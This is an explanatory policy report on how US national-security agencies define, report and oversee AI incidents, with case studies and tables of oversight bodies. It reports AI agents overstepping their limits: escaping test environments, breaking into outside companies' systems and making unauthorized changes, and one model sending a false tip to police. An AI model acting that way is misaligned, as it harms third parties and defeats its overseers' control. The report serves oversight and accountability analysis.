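The White House's NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing, fixing and recovering from "performance degradation" and "data loss or spillage" in AI systems. Spillage usually means that secret information has reached a system or person not cleared for it. The definition covers both malfunctions and attacks but does not mention harm to people or unlawful use.

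The term appears nowhere else in the memorandum's public text, so the definition alone creates no obligations. The White House may have meant it for the classified annex or for the governance policy, which must include "reporting requirements". If either document uses the definition, its gaps will affect what agencies have to report. Four hypothetical cases show these gaps.

If an analyst pastes a Top Secret report into a model on a Secret network, the data leak is spillage, which the definition clearly covers.

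A model might recommend striking a building that the enemy left years ago. If a software update made the model worse at detecting such changes, its performance has degraded. But if the model has always made this mistake, or reasoned correctly from an outdated record, its performance has not degraded and the case may not count as an incident.

Suppose an officer, without legal authority, tells a model to build a profile of an American journalist, and it does so quickly and accurately. The definition of an incident does not cover this surveillance because no data is lost and the model does not malfunction.

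An agent told to look for weaknesses in a practice network might break into a real one. The definition would allow an official to call this a malfunction or to argue that the agent did its job too well.

A definition based on consequences would work better. It could cover any event in which an AI system contributed to death, injury, a breach of the law or an unauthorized action, whether or not the software worked as designed.

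### Where each case would go

In NSPM-12, the White House ordered new reporting standards for incidents on national security systems. The NSA's director had until August 11, 2026, to recommend them, including thresholds for when agencies must report. The Committee on National Security Systems then had 60 days to write them into its policies. Agencies get 60 days after the standards come out to update their own policies. If each body takes the full time allowed, the agencies will finish around December 9.

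NSPM-12 is about cybersecurity and mentions AI only when it cites the title of NSPM-11. It sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents and does not require anyone to publish them. It also does not define "incident", but federal information-security law does, in the same section of the U.S. Code that defines national security systems. That definition includes violations of law and of acceptable-use policies, so read literally, it could cover an illegal surveillance query. However, a cybersecurity office might not treat a successful search by an authorized user as an incident.

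The table shows the likeliest channel for each case. The wrong target appears twice because the channel depends on who was hurt.

| Case | Main channel | Who receives the report | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Cyber incident report | The NSA's director, or the chief information officer for the Pentagon, the intelligence community or the federal government | Depends on the new standards | Nothing required |
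| Wrong target, civilians hurt | Civilian-harm assessment | The command responsible, then Pentagon leaders | Often months for a full investigation | Sometimes a summary or a redacted report |
| Wrong target, friendly troops hurt | Friendly-fire or mishap investigation | The chain of command and military safety officials | First alert quickly, findings after months | Often a summary or a redacted legal report |
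| Illegal surveillance query | Report of questionable intelligence activity | Agency lawyers and inspectors, then the president's Intelligence Oversight Board | At once if serious, otherwise usually quarterly | Normally nothing |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | None of its own | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage |

Military mishaps often lead to two investigations. The safety investigation is meant to prevent a repeat, and the military can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they admit mistakes. The legal investigation gathers evidence for disciplinary action, compensation claims and public disclosure. The safety investigation may better explain how an operator came to trust a faulty model, but outsiders normally see only the legal one.

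Reports of questionable intelligence activities can stay secret for years. In December 2014, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued, the NSA released heavily redacted copies of more than a decade of its reports to the Intelligence Oversight Board. Some described analysts misusing surveillance tools for personal reasons. Such reports can therefore reveal illegal queries, but they focus on what the person did. If an AI model had suggested the search or failed to warn that the subject was American, the report might not record it.

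Incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions are the hardest to assign to a reporting channel. If the agent copies secret files to the wrong network, security staff will report a data spill. If it damages a foreign company's computers, the matter may go to lawyers or diplomats. If it does no visible harm, perhaps nobody outside the team will hear of it, even though a harmless incident can alert the agency to a problem before it causes damage.

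### State deadlines stop at the classified network

State laws require companies that develop frontier models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November.

In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If a model on a Secret network helped cause a death, its developer might never find out, and the 15 days would never begin. Even if one of the developer's cleared engineers found out, state law could not authorize them to give classified details to state officials. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is one of the grounds for reporting, also excludes lawful federal activity.

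Even reports of civilian incidents, which go to California's emergency services office, are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the combined reports. Companies must publish safety documents of their own, but they may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

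The Pentagon could adopt that last rule for its own incident reports without revealing anything secret. If officials cut two pages about radar performance from a report, readers can at least ask an inspector to check the missing pages, but only if they know that the report exists and that the pages were cut.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. An OpenAI agent escaped a restricted test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models got into three companies' systems, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests*. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September.

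A short disclosure can contain a lot of information, as the account of Meta's case shows. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) names the model, Muse Spark 1.1, and the outside testing firm, Irregular, whose configuration error gave the model internet access. The model then found a flaw in another company's service, used it to break in and made unauthorized changes. The account does not name the victim or describe the flaw in enough detail for anyone to copy the attack.

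A military tester could learn from those few facts to check the network connection before a test, because a model may treat a real system as part of the exercise. An agency that had the same accident on a classified range could publish a similar account without naming the range, the mission or the tool, but current rules do not require it to.

The companies write these accounts themselves, so a developer chooses how to describe its model's behavior and may emphasize a contractor's mistake over its own. A victim outside the company, such as Hugging Face, can dispute the account, but the victim of a classified incident may not know that AI was involved.

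Civilian disclosure can also be slow. In July 2026 a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic made the case public in October. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until someone noticed the tip. The company needed better monitoring, and an agency whose agents take thousands of actions a day would need it too.

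### The confidential measures of August 2026

Soon after these incidents, AI companies met White House officials on August 4 to discuss the framework for early government testing of models. The week before, lawmakers had called for a government-held "kill switch", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers also criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, while companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts.

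The White House withheld the framework and announced no agreement after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before the result was known, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the framework could bring "defined criteria, timelines" and a way to deploy models safely, but he was expressing the company's hope rather than describing the text.

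Channel Insider identified the most important gaps for incident reporting. It is unclear how developers must respond when a test finds a problem, and what information reaches business customers. If government testers discovered that a model tends to leave its test environment, the framework might require the developer to fix the fault before release, to warn trusted partners, or to do nothing, and a hospital buying the model could not tell which.

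Semafor suggested that officials might be hiding very little, because they had not yet worked out much of a method. Even so, secrecy makes any reporting duty hard to enforce, because outsiders who do not know what a company must report cannot tell when it has failed to do so. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in the group's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that rules can restrain companies only if people outside the companies know them.

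### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Governments have explained a deadly failure of military automation before. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot's software followed programmed rules and did not learn from data as modern AI does, but its operators faced the similar problem of having very little time to decide whether to trust its output.

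Britain's defense ministry published its findings on the Tornado shootdown in May 2004. The Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, because its criteria for that threat were too broad. The Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot's crew, who were short of communications equipment and believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

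The US military released a summary of its inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown in December 2004. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, published an unclassified summary of its wider study the next month. The board found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but there were few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights over Iraq.

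The published findings on the Patriot shootings distinguish a software fault from a broken transponder, poor communications and misplaced trust, each of which needs a different remedy. Publication let allies that owned Patriots and engineers working on other weapons read the findings, but it took more than a year. The second shooting came ten days after the first, too soon for any publication to prevent it, and only fast warnings inside the military could have stopped it.

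### The strike on the school in Minab

The most serious known case from the 2026 war is the February 28 strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles hit the school and that 157 people died, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

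The Pentagon has not published a finding on whether AI contributed. Public information comes mainly from unnamed officials, satellite images and reporters' reconstructions, and the accounts changed over the year.

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software had caused the error behind a deadly strike on a school in Iran. The newspaper said Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and old information. Just Security described a preliminary military inquiry that traced the error to an outdated target record at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

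Later reports described a larger role for software. As early as 2019, an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. EconoTimes, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, trusted its recommendations too much.

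Some of those staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to American reporting summarized in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, these staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never promised.

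A July letter from 25 senators, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites press claims that the system did contain warnings about the age of the intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If the warnings existed, the main remedy is to give officers enough time and authority to stop a strike. If they did not, the software needs a check for old data. The investigation could settle whether the warnings existed, but until the Pentagon releases it, other headquarters using Maven must guess which problem they have.

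The "human error" and "AI error" descriptions are largely compatible. People left an old record in the database, software turned it into a recommendation, and people quickly approved it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not mean the person had a realistic chance of catching the mistake.

Minab might not count as an AI incident under NSPM-11's definition. Maven apparently processed the record it had, so its performance had not degraded, and nobody lost any data.

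### A finished report that nobody could read

The case also shows that an incident can go through an official reporting channel without the public learning the findings. On March 10 a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April, but KEYT reported in July that the command was still reviewing it. The senators asked for an unclassified version by July 20.

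As of late October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. An election has no bearing on whether a detail would help an enemy, though officials may have had legitimate corrections to make, and a long investigation of a complicated strike is not unusual. According to AP (2026), President Trump told reporters that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible.

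Soon after becoming defense secretary, Hegseth had also sharply reduced the office meant to prevent such strikes, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to carry out its civilian-harm policy, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026). ScheerPost is an opinionated outlet, but its account fits the reported cuts.

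Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That judgment does not depend on the role of AI, because a command must check its targets however the list was produced.

### Reasons for silence and what it costs

Commanders have sound reasons to keep some incidents secret. An enemy that learns a targeting model mistakes a certain kind of tarpaulin for an empty truck could exploit the error by using those tarpaulins. A report on a mistranslated call can reveal that the United States intercepted it. Even the date of a failure may expose an ongoing operation. Witnesses may also speak more freely when they do not expect their statements to be published.

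These reasons apply to particular details, and most weaken with time. They are much less convincing reasons to withhold the general cause of an accident after the flaw is fixed. Embarrassment is not a legitimate reason to classify information, but outsiders can seldom tell when it is the real reason.

Secrecy about incidents is especially harmful with AI because many organizations use copies of the same model, and a fault in the model exists in every copy. Suppose a model drops the word "not" from one translation in 10,000, and ten agencies each use it for 2,000 translations a day. Each agency will see the error about once every five days and may dismiss it as a fluke. Together they would see it about twice a day and could soon find the pattern. If they aren't allowed to tell each other, the fault can persist for months, and the developer, which could look for the cause, may never hear about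 it.

Civilian customers may be using a closely related model. A hospital or an airline would want to know that the model omits negations such as "not", but it does not need to know where the military found the fault.

### Ways to share the lessons

A shared database for cleared users would spread warnings fastest. Agencies would enter the model's version, the task, what went wrong and any workaround, without describing the operation. Two presidential memoranda already provide for parts of such a system. NSPM-11 orders shared exchanges for data and models across several secure networks, which could also carry fault reports. NSPM-12 makes the NSA director responsible for circulating information about vulnerabilities in national security systems and allows the director to issue emergency directives when a serious security threat appears.

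The database would need rules that NSPM-12 does not supply. It would have to accept reports of ordinary errors and unlawful uses as well as security threats. Developers' staff with security clearances should see the technical entries about their own models. Another body should be able to check that the NSA does not withhold faults that embarrass it or that it hopes to exploit. People will stop filing reports if commanders use them to punish those who file.

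Sanitized summaries would reach people without clearances. An agency could describe the kind of failure and add an invented example that reproduces it. Officials can also publish general lessons, as the NSA did in its October guidance on agents that act outside their user's intent. But a summary vague enough to be safe may be useless. Reporting only that "an AI tool produced inaccurate output" helps nobody, and naming the model and version helps enemies as well as users. Officials could tell the developer first and publish the details once a corrected version is in use.

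Delayed release suits incidents involving death or other grave harm, where the public needs an account of who decided what. The Patriot inquiries show that it can work. Minab shows that the release date should not depend on the officials whose decisions are under investigation. A fixed limit, such as one year, would be safer, with extensions only if an official outside the command agrees in writing that releasing a particular passage would still cause damage.

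As a much simpler first step, agencies could publish a yearly count of AI incidents by type. The count would reveal no target, source or flaw. It would also help show whether the reporting system works, because if an agency with a million users records no incidents in a year, some are almost certainly going unreported.

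## Oversight by Congress, inspectors, courts and the press

A yearly count of AI incidents would be of little use unless someone outside the agency could check it. In the United States, several bodies can look into classified programs, but they differ in what they can force an agency to hand over and what they can tell the public.

| Overseer | Access to classified AI programs | What it can compel | What it can publish |
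|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services and intelligence committees | Broad, though the president can limit notice of some covert actions to eight leaders | Documents and testimony; can also cut funding | Unclassified reports; secret material usually only with the executive branch's agreement |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Broad at the Pentagon, patchy at intelligence agencies | Can sue for records, but not for designated foreign intelligence records | Unclassified reports |
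| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Documents, including from contractors | Unclassified or redacted reports |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programs | Agency records; can ask the attorney general to subpoena others | Unclassified reports |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Surveillance that needs its approval | Can refuse or restrict the surveillance | Opinions, after officials remove secrets |
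| Ordinary courts | Evidence relevant to a case | Evidence from the parties, unless a privilege applies | Most rulings and filings |

### The committees

By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and receive reports on its special access programs. Members of Congress need no security clearance, but their aides, who do most of the technical reading, must have one. Congress closed its science advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, so the committees now rely on small staffs, GAO's specialists and the agencies they oversee to explain how a model works.

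The committees' strongest power is over money. The Senate's spending bill for fiscal 2027 gives the Pentagon and the intelligence community nearly $1.1 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Congress could withhold part of that until an agency delivered an overdue report on AI.

Members of Congress have limited power to make secrets public. In spring 2026 the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence to publish a secret surveillance ruling within 15 days. The ruling still appeared unpublished on June 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Senate has a procedure for releasing secrets over a president's objection, but senators have been very reluctant to use it.

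### What Congress ordered

Congress makes most of its AI rules for these agencies in the yearly defense authorization act, which often includes the intelligence authorization act. The fiscal 2025 act wrote the NSA's AI Security Center into law, as Lawfare noted, and required reports on autonomous weapons.

The fiscal 2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025, went further. It barred intelligence agencies from using the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press. It also extended the intelligence community's AI policies to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments, according to the advocacy group AFPI. Without that provision, an agency might have argued that the policies didn't apply to a commercial chatbot because it was ordinary office software.

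The main Pentagon provisions came with deadlines:

| Section | What Congress ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for AI systems, then a report on threats and defenses | Mid-June 2026 for the policy, August 31, 2026 for the report |
| 1533 | A team to assess AI models, and a framework for doing so | June 2026 for the team, June 2027 for the framework, 2028 for assessments of major systems |
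| 1535 | An AI Futures Steering Committee | April 1, 2026 for the committee, January 31, 2027 for its report |

The dates for the team and the framework come from AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, and the other dates come from AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* and its companion summaries. A separate section of the NDAA called for isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI.

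The assessment team is the closest thing in law to a single Pentagon examiner of AI models. Its framework must set performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, and check compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The compliance check gives those principles, which date from 2020, some continuing legal weight. But the chief digital and AI officer leads the team, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, and that officer's organization also buys AI for the Pentagon, so a harsh assessment could embarrass the office that chose the model. The team must also disband by 2030, perhaps only two years after it assesses the major systems.

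The steering committee must meet every quarter, forecast where AI is going and analyze what adversaries are developing, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. The deputy defense secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees, as Harper (2025) reported.

Neither the team nor the steering committee had produced anything public by early December 2026. Congress told them to report to lawmakers, not to the public, so the team may have started on time and the committee may have met three times without outsiders knowing. The committee's report is due at the end of January, and it will be the first work that outsiders can ask whether the committee delivered.

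### The 2027 bill and the new majorities

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill at the start of December. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could replace the current patchwork of reporting channels. It also included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. If both become law, officials will have to report more failures and approve models faster.

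Senator Mike Rounds wants to revive Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act by attaching it to the defense bill before the new Congress begins, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Section 702, which expired in June 2026, let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target. This collection included messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners.

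Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when their committee majorities will be able to decide which hearings to hold and whom to subpoena. In 2026, Democratic senators could only write letters asking for the Minab report or the Pentagon's AI agreements, and officials could let the senators' deadlines pass. Subpoenas can still take months to enforce, and any classified information they produce will remain classified.

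The new chairs probably won't all be tougher on the agencies. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 during the current session because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, also favors renewal before the handover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) names Jack Reed and Adam Smith as the senior Democrats on the armed services committees. They would normally become chairs. Relations with the Pentagon were already poor under Republican control, with public disagreements through the past year, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

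### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has had a dedicated team of scientists and engineers since 2019. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. It has since examined how the Pentagon buys AI and how staff cuts in 2025 weakened weapons testing. GAO's main weakness is its limited access to intelligence agencies. It can sue most agencies that withhold records, but not for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An audit of an NSA model therefore depends largely on the NSA's cooperation.

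Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as head of GAO ended in December 2025, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee considered Eric Ueland for the job in November 2026 (*Nominations*, 2026). Ueland had been a senior official in Trump's budget office, so the Senate has reason to ask how he would treat audits that office disliked. Once he was in the post, though, the law would make him unusually hard to remove.

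Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine and report to both the agency head and Congress. The defense secretary can block a review by the Pentagon inspector general on national security grounds if it involves intelligence matters or operational plans, but must explain the decision to Congress. The CIA's director has a similar power.

In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A month later, Hendrix (2025) listed inspectors among several groups of officials whose firings judges had found likely illegal. That September a federal judge ruled that the inspectors' removals broke the law but did not reinstate them, because Trump could give the notice and fire them again.

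The firings did not silence the Pentagon inspector's office, which in 2026 finished its classified review of Maven and criticized the department's record on preventing civilian harm. The firings' effect on which subjects inspectors choose is harder to see, because an inspector who decides that reviewing a favored AI program is not worth the risk produces no report. Other oversight bodies remain weak. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that several officials confirmed in August 2026 were taking over agencies that the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened.

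### The privacy board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the September 11 attacks to check that counterterrorism programs respect privacy. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Its members can read classified files, and its staff includes technologists, so it is better suited than most overseers to examine a model that flags suspected terrorists. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked surveillance documents in 2013, the board's inquiries led officials to declassify more than 100 facts, its chair at the time said, according to Lawfare.

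In early 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the three sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025, reasoning that unlimited power to fire members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order on July 1. It then paused the appeal to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

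In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter* that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The privacy board case was still open in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the fired members. Days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported on a hearing about removals from two small boards. After *Slaughter*, the fired members will have great difficulty winning.

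The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has kept working without a quorum. Beth Williams, its only member, explained in a 2025 speech that the board had adopted a policy before losing its quorum that allows staff reports to be published as long as one member remains. In its April 2026 study of Section 702, the board warned that officials could miss threats if they fail to search for Americans' information where appropriate. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) replied that a report from a single member could not be independent. Jake Laperruque, a privacy advocate, called it a "BethCLOB report", combining Williams's first name with the board's initials.

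That criticism is fair about the structure but does not prove the findings wrong. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, another staff report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor, so the remaining staff do criticize agencies. The board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in 2024, but its 2026 publications include no report on AI.

The board could lose its last member, Williams, in late January 2027. Her term was due to end in January 2026, and members can stay for only a year afterward. Unless the Senate confirms her or someone else to a new term by then, nobody will be left to release staff reports.

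### The secret surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the only outside overseer that routinely decides whether a secret program may continue. Under Section 702, it reviewed each year the government's rules for choosing targets and searching the data collected. It must now appoint outside lawyers or experts for a second opinion in those reviews. But it has no inspectors of its own and relies on the government to report violations.

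In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that an FBI "filtering" tool allowed searches for Americans' information that no one counted or tracked, according to the Brennan Center. An agent could look up a foreign suspect's messages, then filter them to show only those exchanged with one American. This was in effect a search for the American, but the system might not record it as one. The FBI reported 5,518 searches for Americans' information in 2024, down from more than 57,000 in 2023. Some of that drop may reflect uncounted searches made with the tool.

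On March 17, 2026, the court approved Section 702 for another year, but the judge objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation, relying on a New York Times report, wrote that the ruling barred the agencies from using such filters to examine a particular person's messages with foreign targets.

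These tools are not publicly known to have used AI, but a language model would make the same problem harder. It could read all of a suspect's messages and list the ten most interesting Americans in them without an analyst naming anyone. That would count as ten searches if a "search" means singling out an American's messages, but as none if a search requires a name. The court could settle the question, but only if the government tells it what the model does.

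The public learned of the 2026 ruling through the press (The American Prospect, 2026). The previous year's opinion was released six months late and with redactions (ODNI, 2025). Most of the court's work produces even less of a written record. James Boasberg, a former judge on the court, told Law360 that when he approved surveillance of a suspected spy, he signed the request and wrote no opinion.

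The court's role may also shrink. Existing Section 702 orders last up to a year, so the court's supervision under the expired law runs out around March 2027. Agencies would then generally need a court order for each target. In June, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley suggested that officials draft an executive order to fill any gap "if necessary". The court does not supervise most surveillance that agencies conduct abroad under executive orders, so it does not review the models that sift that data.

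### Ordinary courts

People who sue an agency because they suspect it spied on them rarely get past the early stages in an ordinary court. They must show that they were spied on, and the proof is usually secret. Even if they can show it, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out, which sometimes ends the case.

Criminal defendants have a better chance of challenging surveillance, because prosecutors must tell them when they plan to use evidence from certain kinds of it. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes one such case. The FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami in 2011, and the government did not disclose its use of Section 702 until after he had pleaded guilty. In December 2024 a federal judge in New York found that some searches of his messages had violated the Constitution, but declined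 to suppress the evidence. An AI model that only suggested whom to investigate would be harder to challenge, because prosecutors might say they used none of its output as evidence.

Companies can do better in court than individuals because they know what the government did to them. That made Anthropic's two lawsuits revealing, but the judges were deciding whether the government could exclude a supplier, not whether soldiers used the model safely.

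### Freedom-of-information requests and leaks

Anyone can ask a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberations. If it refuses or delays, the requester can sue, and a judge decides whether its reasons are good enough. Judges can inspect the documents in private, but on national security they usually defer to officials' sworn explanations.

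The Intercept used this route to obtain the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies. It sued with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and received more than 400 pages, according to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Officials blacked out descriptions of products that the Pentagon had added to the original deals, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. They also withheld the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment.

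That heading shows that the section exists, but because the text is redacted, readers cannot tell whether it lets OpenAI monitor the system or only describes the Pentagon's own checks. The released documents for Google and xAI have no equivalent section. That difference proves little, because the Pentagon had not yet handed over the other companies' agreements for classified networks.

The Intercept did not publish the dates of its request or lawsuit. The first contracts dated from July 2025 and its articles appeared on September 8, 2026, so the oldest records took up to 14 months to reach the public. The February amendment took a little over six months, and by then the models on the networks may already have changed.

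A leak can be much faster. The Times reported the surveillance court's March ruling within 23 days. But anyone who gives classified information to a reporter can go to prison under the Espionage Act, and courts do not accept the public interest as a defense. Leaks also depend on someone being upset enough to risk that, so they are more likely to expose a scandal than a model that is wrong slightly too often.

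### AI and the decision to classify

What Congress, inspectors, courts and the press can tell the public depends on what officials have classified, and the Pentagon now wants AI to help classify information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) on October 5, 2026. A small version must start within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made.

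In a notice, the Air Force blamed the existing manual process for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, thinks automation could reduce mislabeling but could also spread mistakes faster. He also warned that an enemy could piece together a secret from several harmless-looking releases.

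For oversight, which way the system errs matters most. If it wrongly kept 1 percent of that backlog secret, it would hide 1.4 million pages, and few people would know to complain. A wrongly released page is easier to notice and more embarrassing, so officials may tune the system to err toward secrecy. Past decisions would be a poor guide for the system because the Pentagon thinks many of them were wrong. Outsiders could learn more if the department had independent reviewers check a random sample and published both error rates. The department has not publicly identified the AI models it will use.

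### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower's protection depends on who employs them and whom they tell.

| Person | Protected when reporting to | Where protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency employee or contractor | Supervisors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees | The press; appeals mostly stay inside the executive branch |
| Member of the armed forces | Commanders, inspectors general and members of Congress | The press; secrets may go only to people cleared to hear them |
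| Employee of a Pentagon contractor | Inspectors general, GAO, Congress and Pentagon contract officials | Work for intelligence agencies, which the law excludes |
| AI company's safety staff, under California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general, federal authorities and company managers | Classified information; employees outside safety roles |

Several sets of whistleblower rules may cover an engineer at an AI company at once. If she works on a Pentagon contract and reports a breach of the law to the inspector general, the law bars the company from punishing her, and she can eventually take a retaliation claim to a jury. If she saw the same breach while working for the CIA, she would have to rely on the weaker rules for intelligence work.

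Agency staff who report problems are most vulnerable through their security clearances. The law forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation, but courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions, and an analyst can't do the job without a clearance. In September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no more anonymous complaints" as he announced changes to the Pentagon's inspector general process. That could discourage people with valid complaints whose bosses might retaliate.

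### One analyst's complaint

An NSA analyst might use a model that ranks intercepted messages for possible links to terrorism, and come to believe that it is unlawfully flagging Americans because of their religion.

| Route | What she can do | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and agency lawyers | Report a possible violation | They decide that the flags are lawful, or that a flag is not a search |
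| Inspector general | File a complaint, which can go to Congress as an "urgent concern" | The inspector finds it not credible, or officials dispute that it is urgent |
| Intelligence committees | Contact them, after telling the inspector and following security instructions | The chair takes no interest, or members cannot discuss it publicly |
| GAO | Send a tip | The NSA resists giving auditors access |
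| Privacy board | Brief its staff | It has no quorum, and perhaps soon no members |
| Surveillance court | Nothing directly; the government must report the violation | Lawyers see no violation, or the data came from surveillance outside the court's reach |
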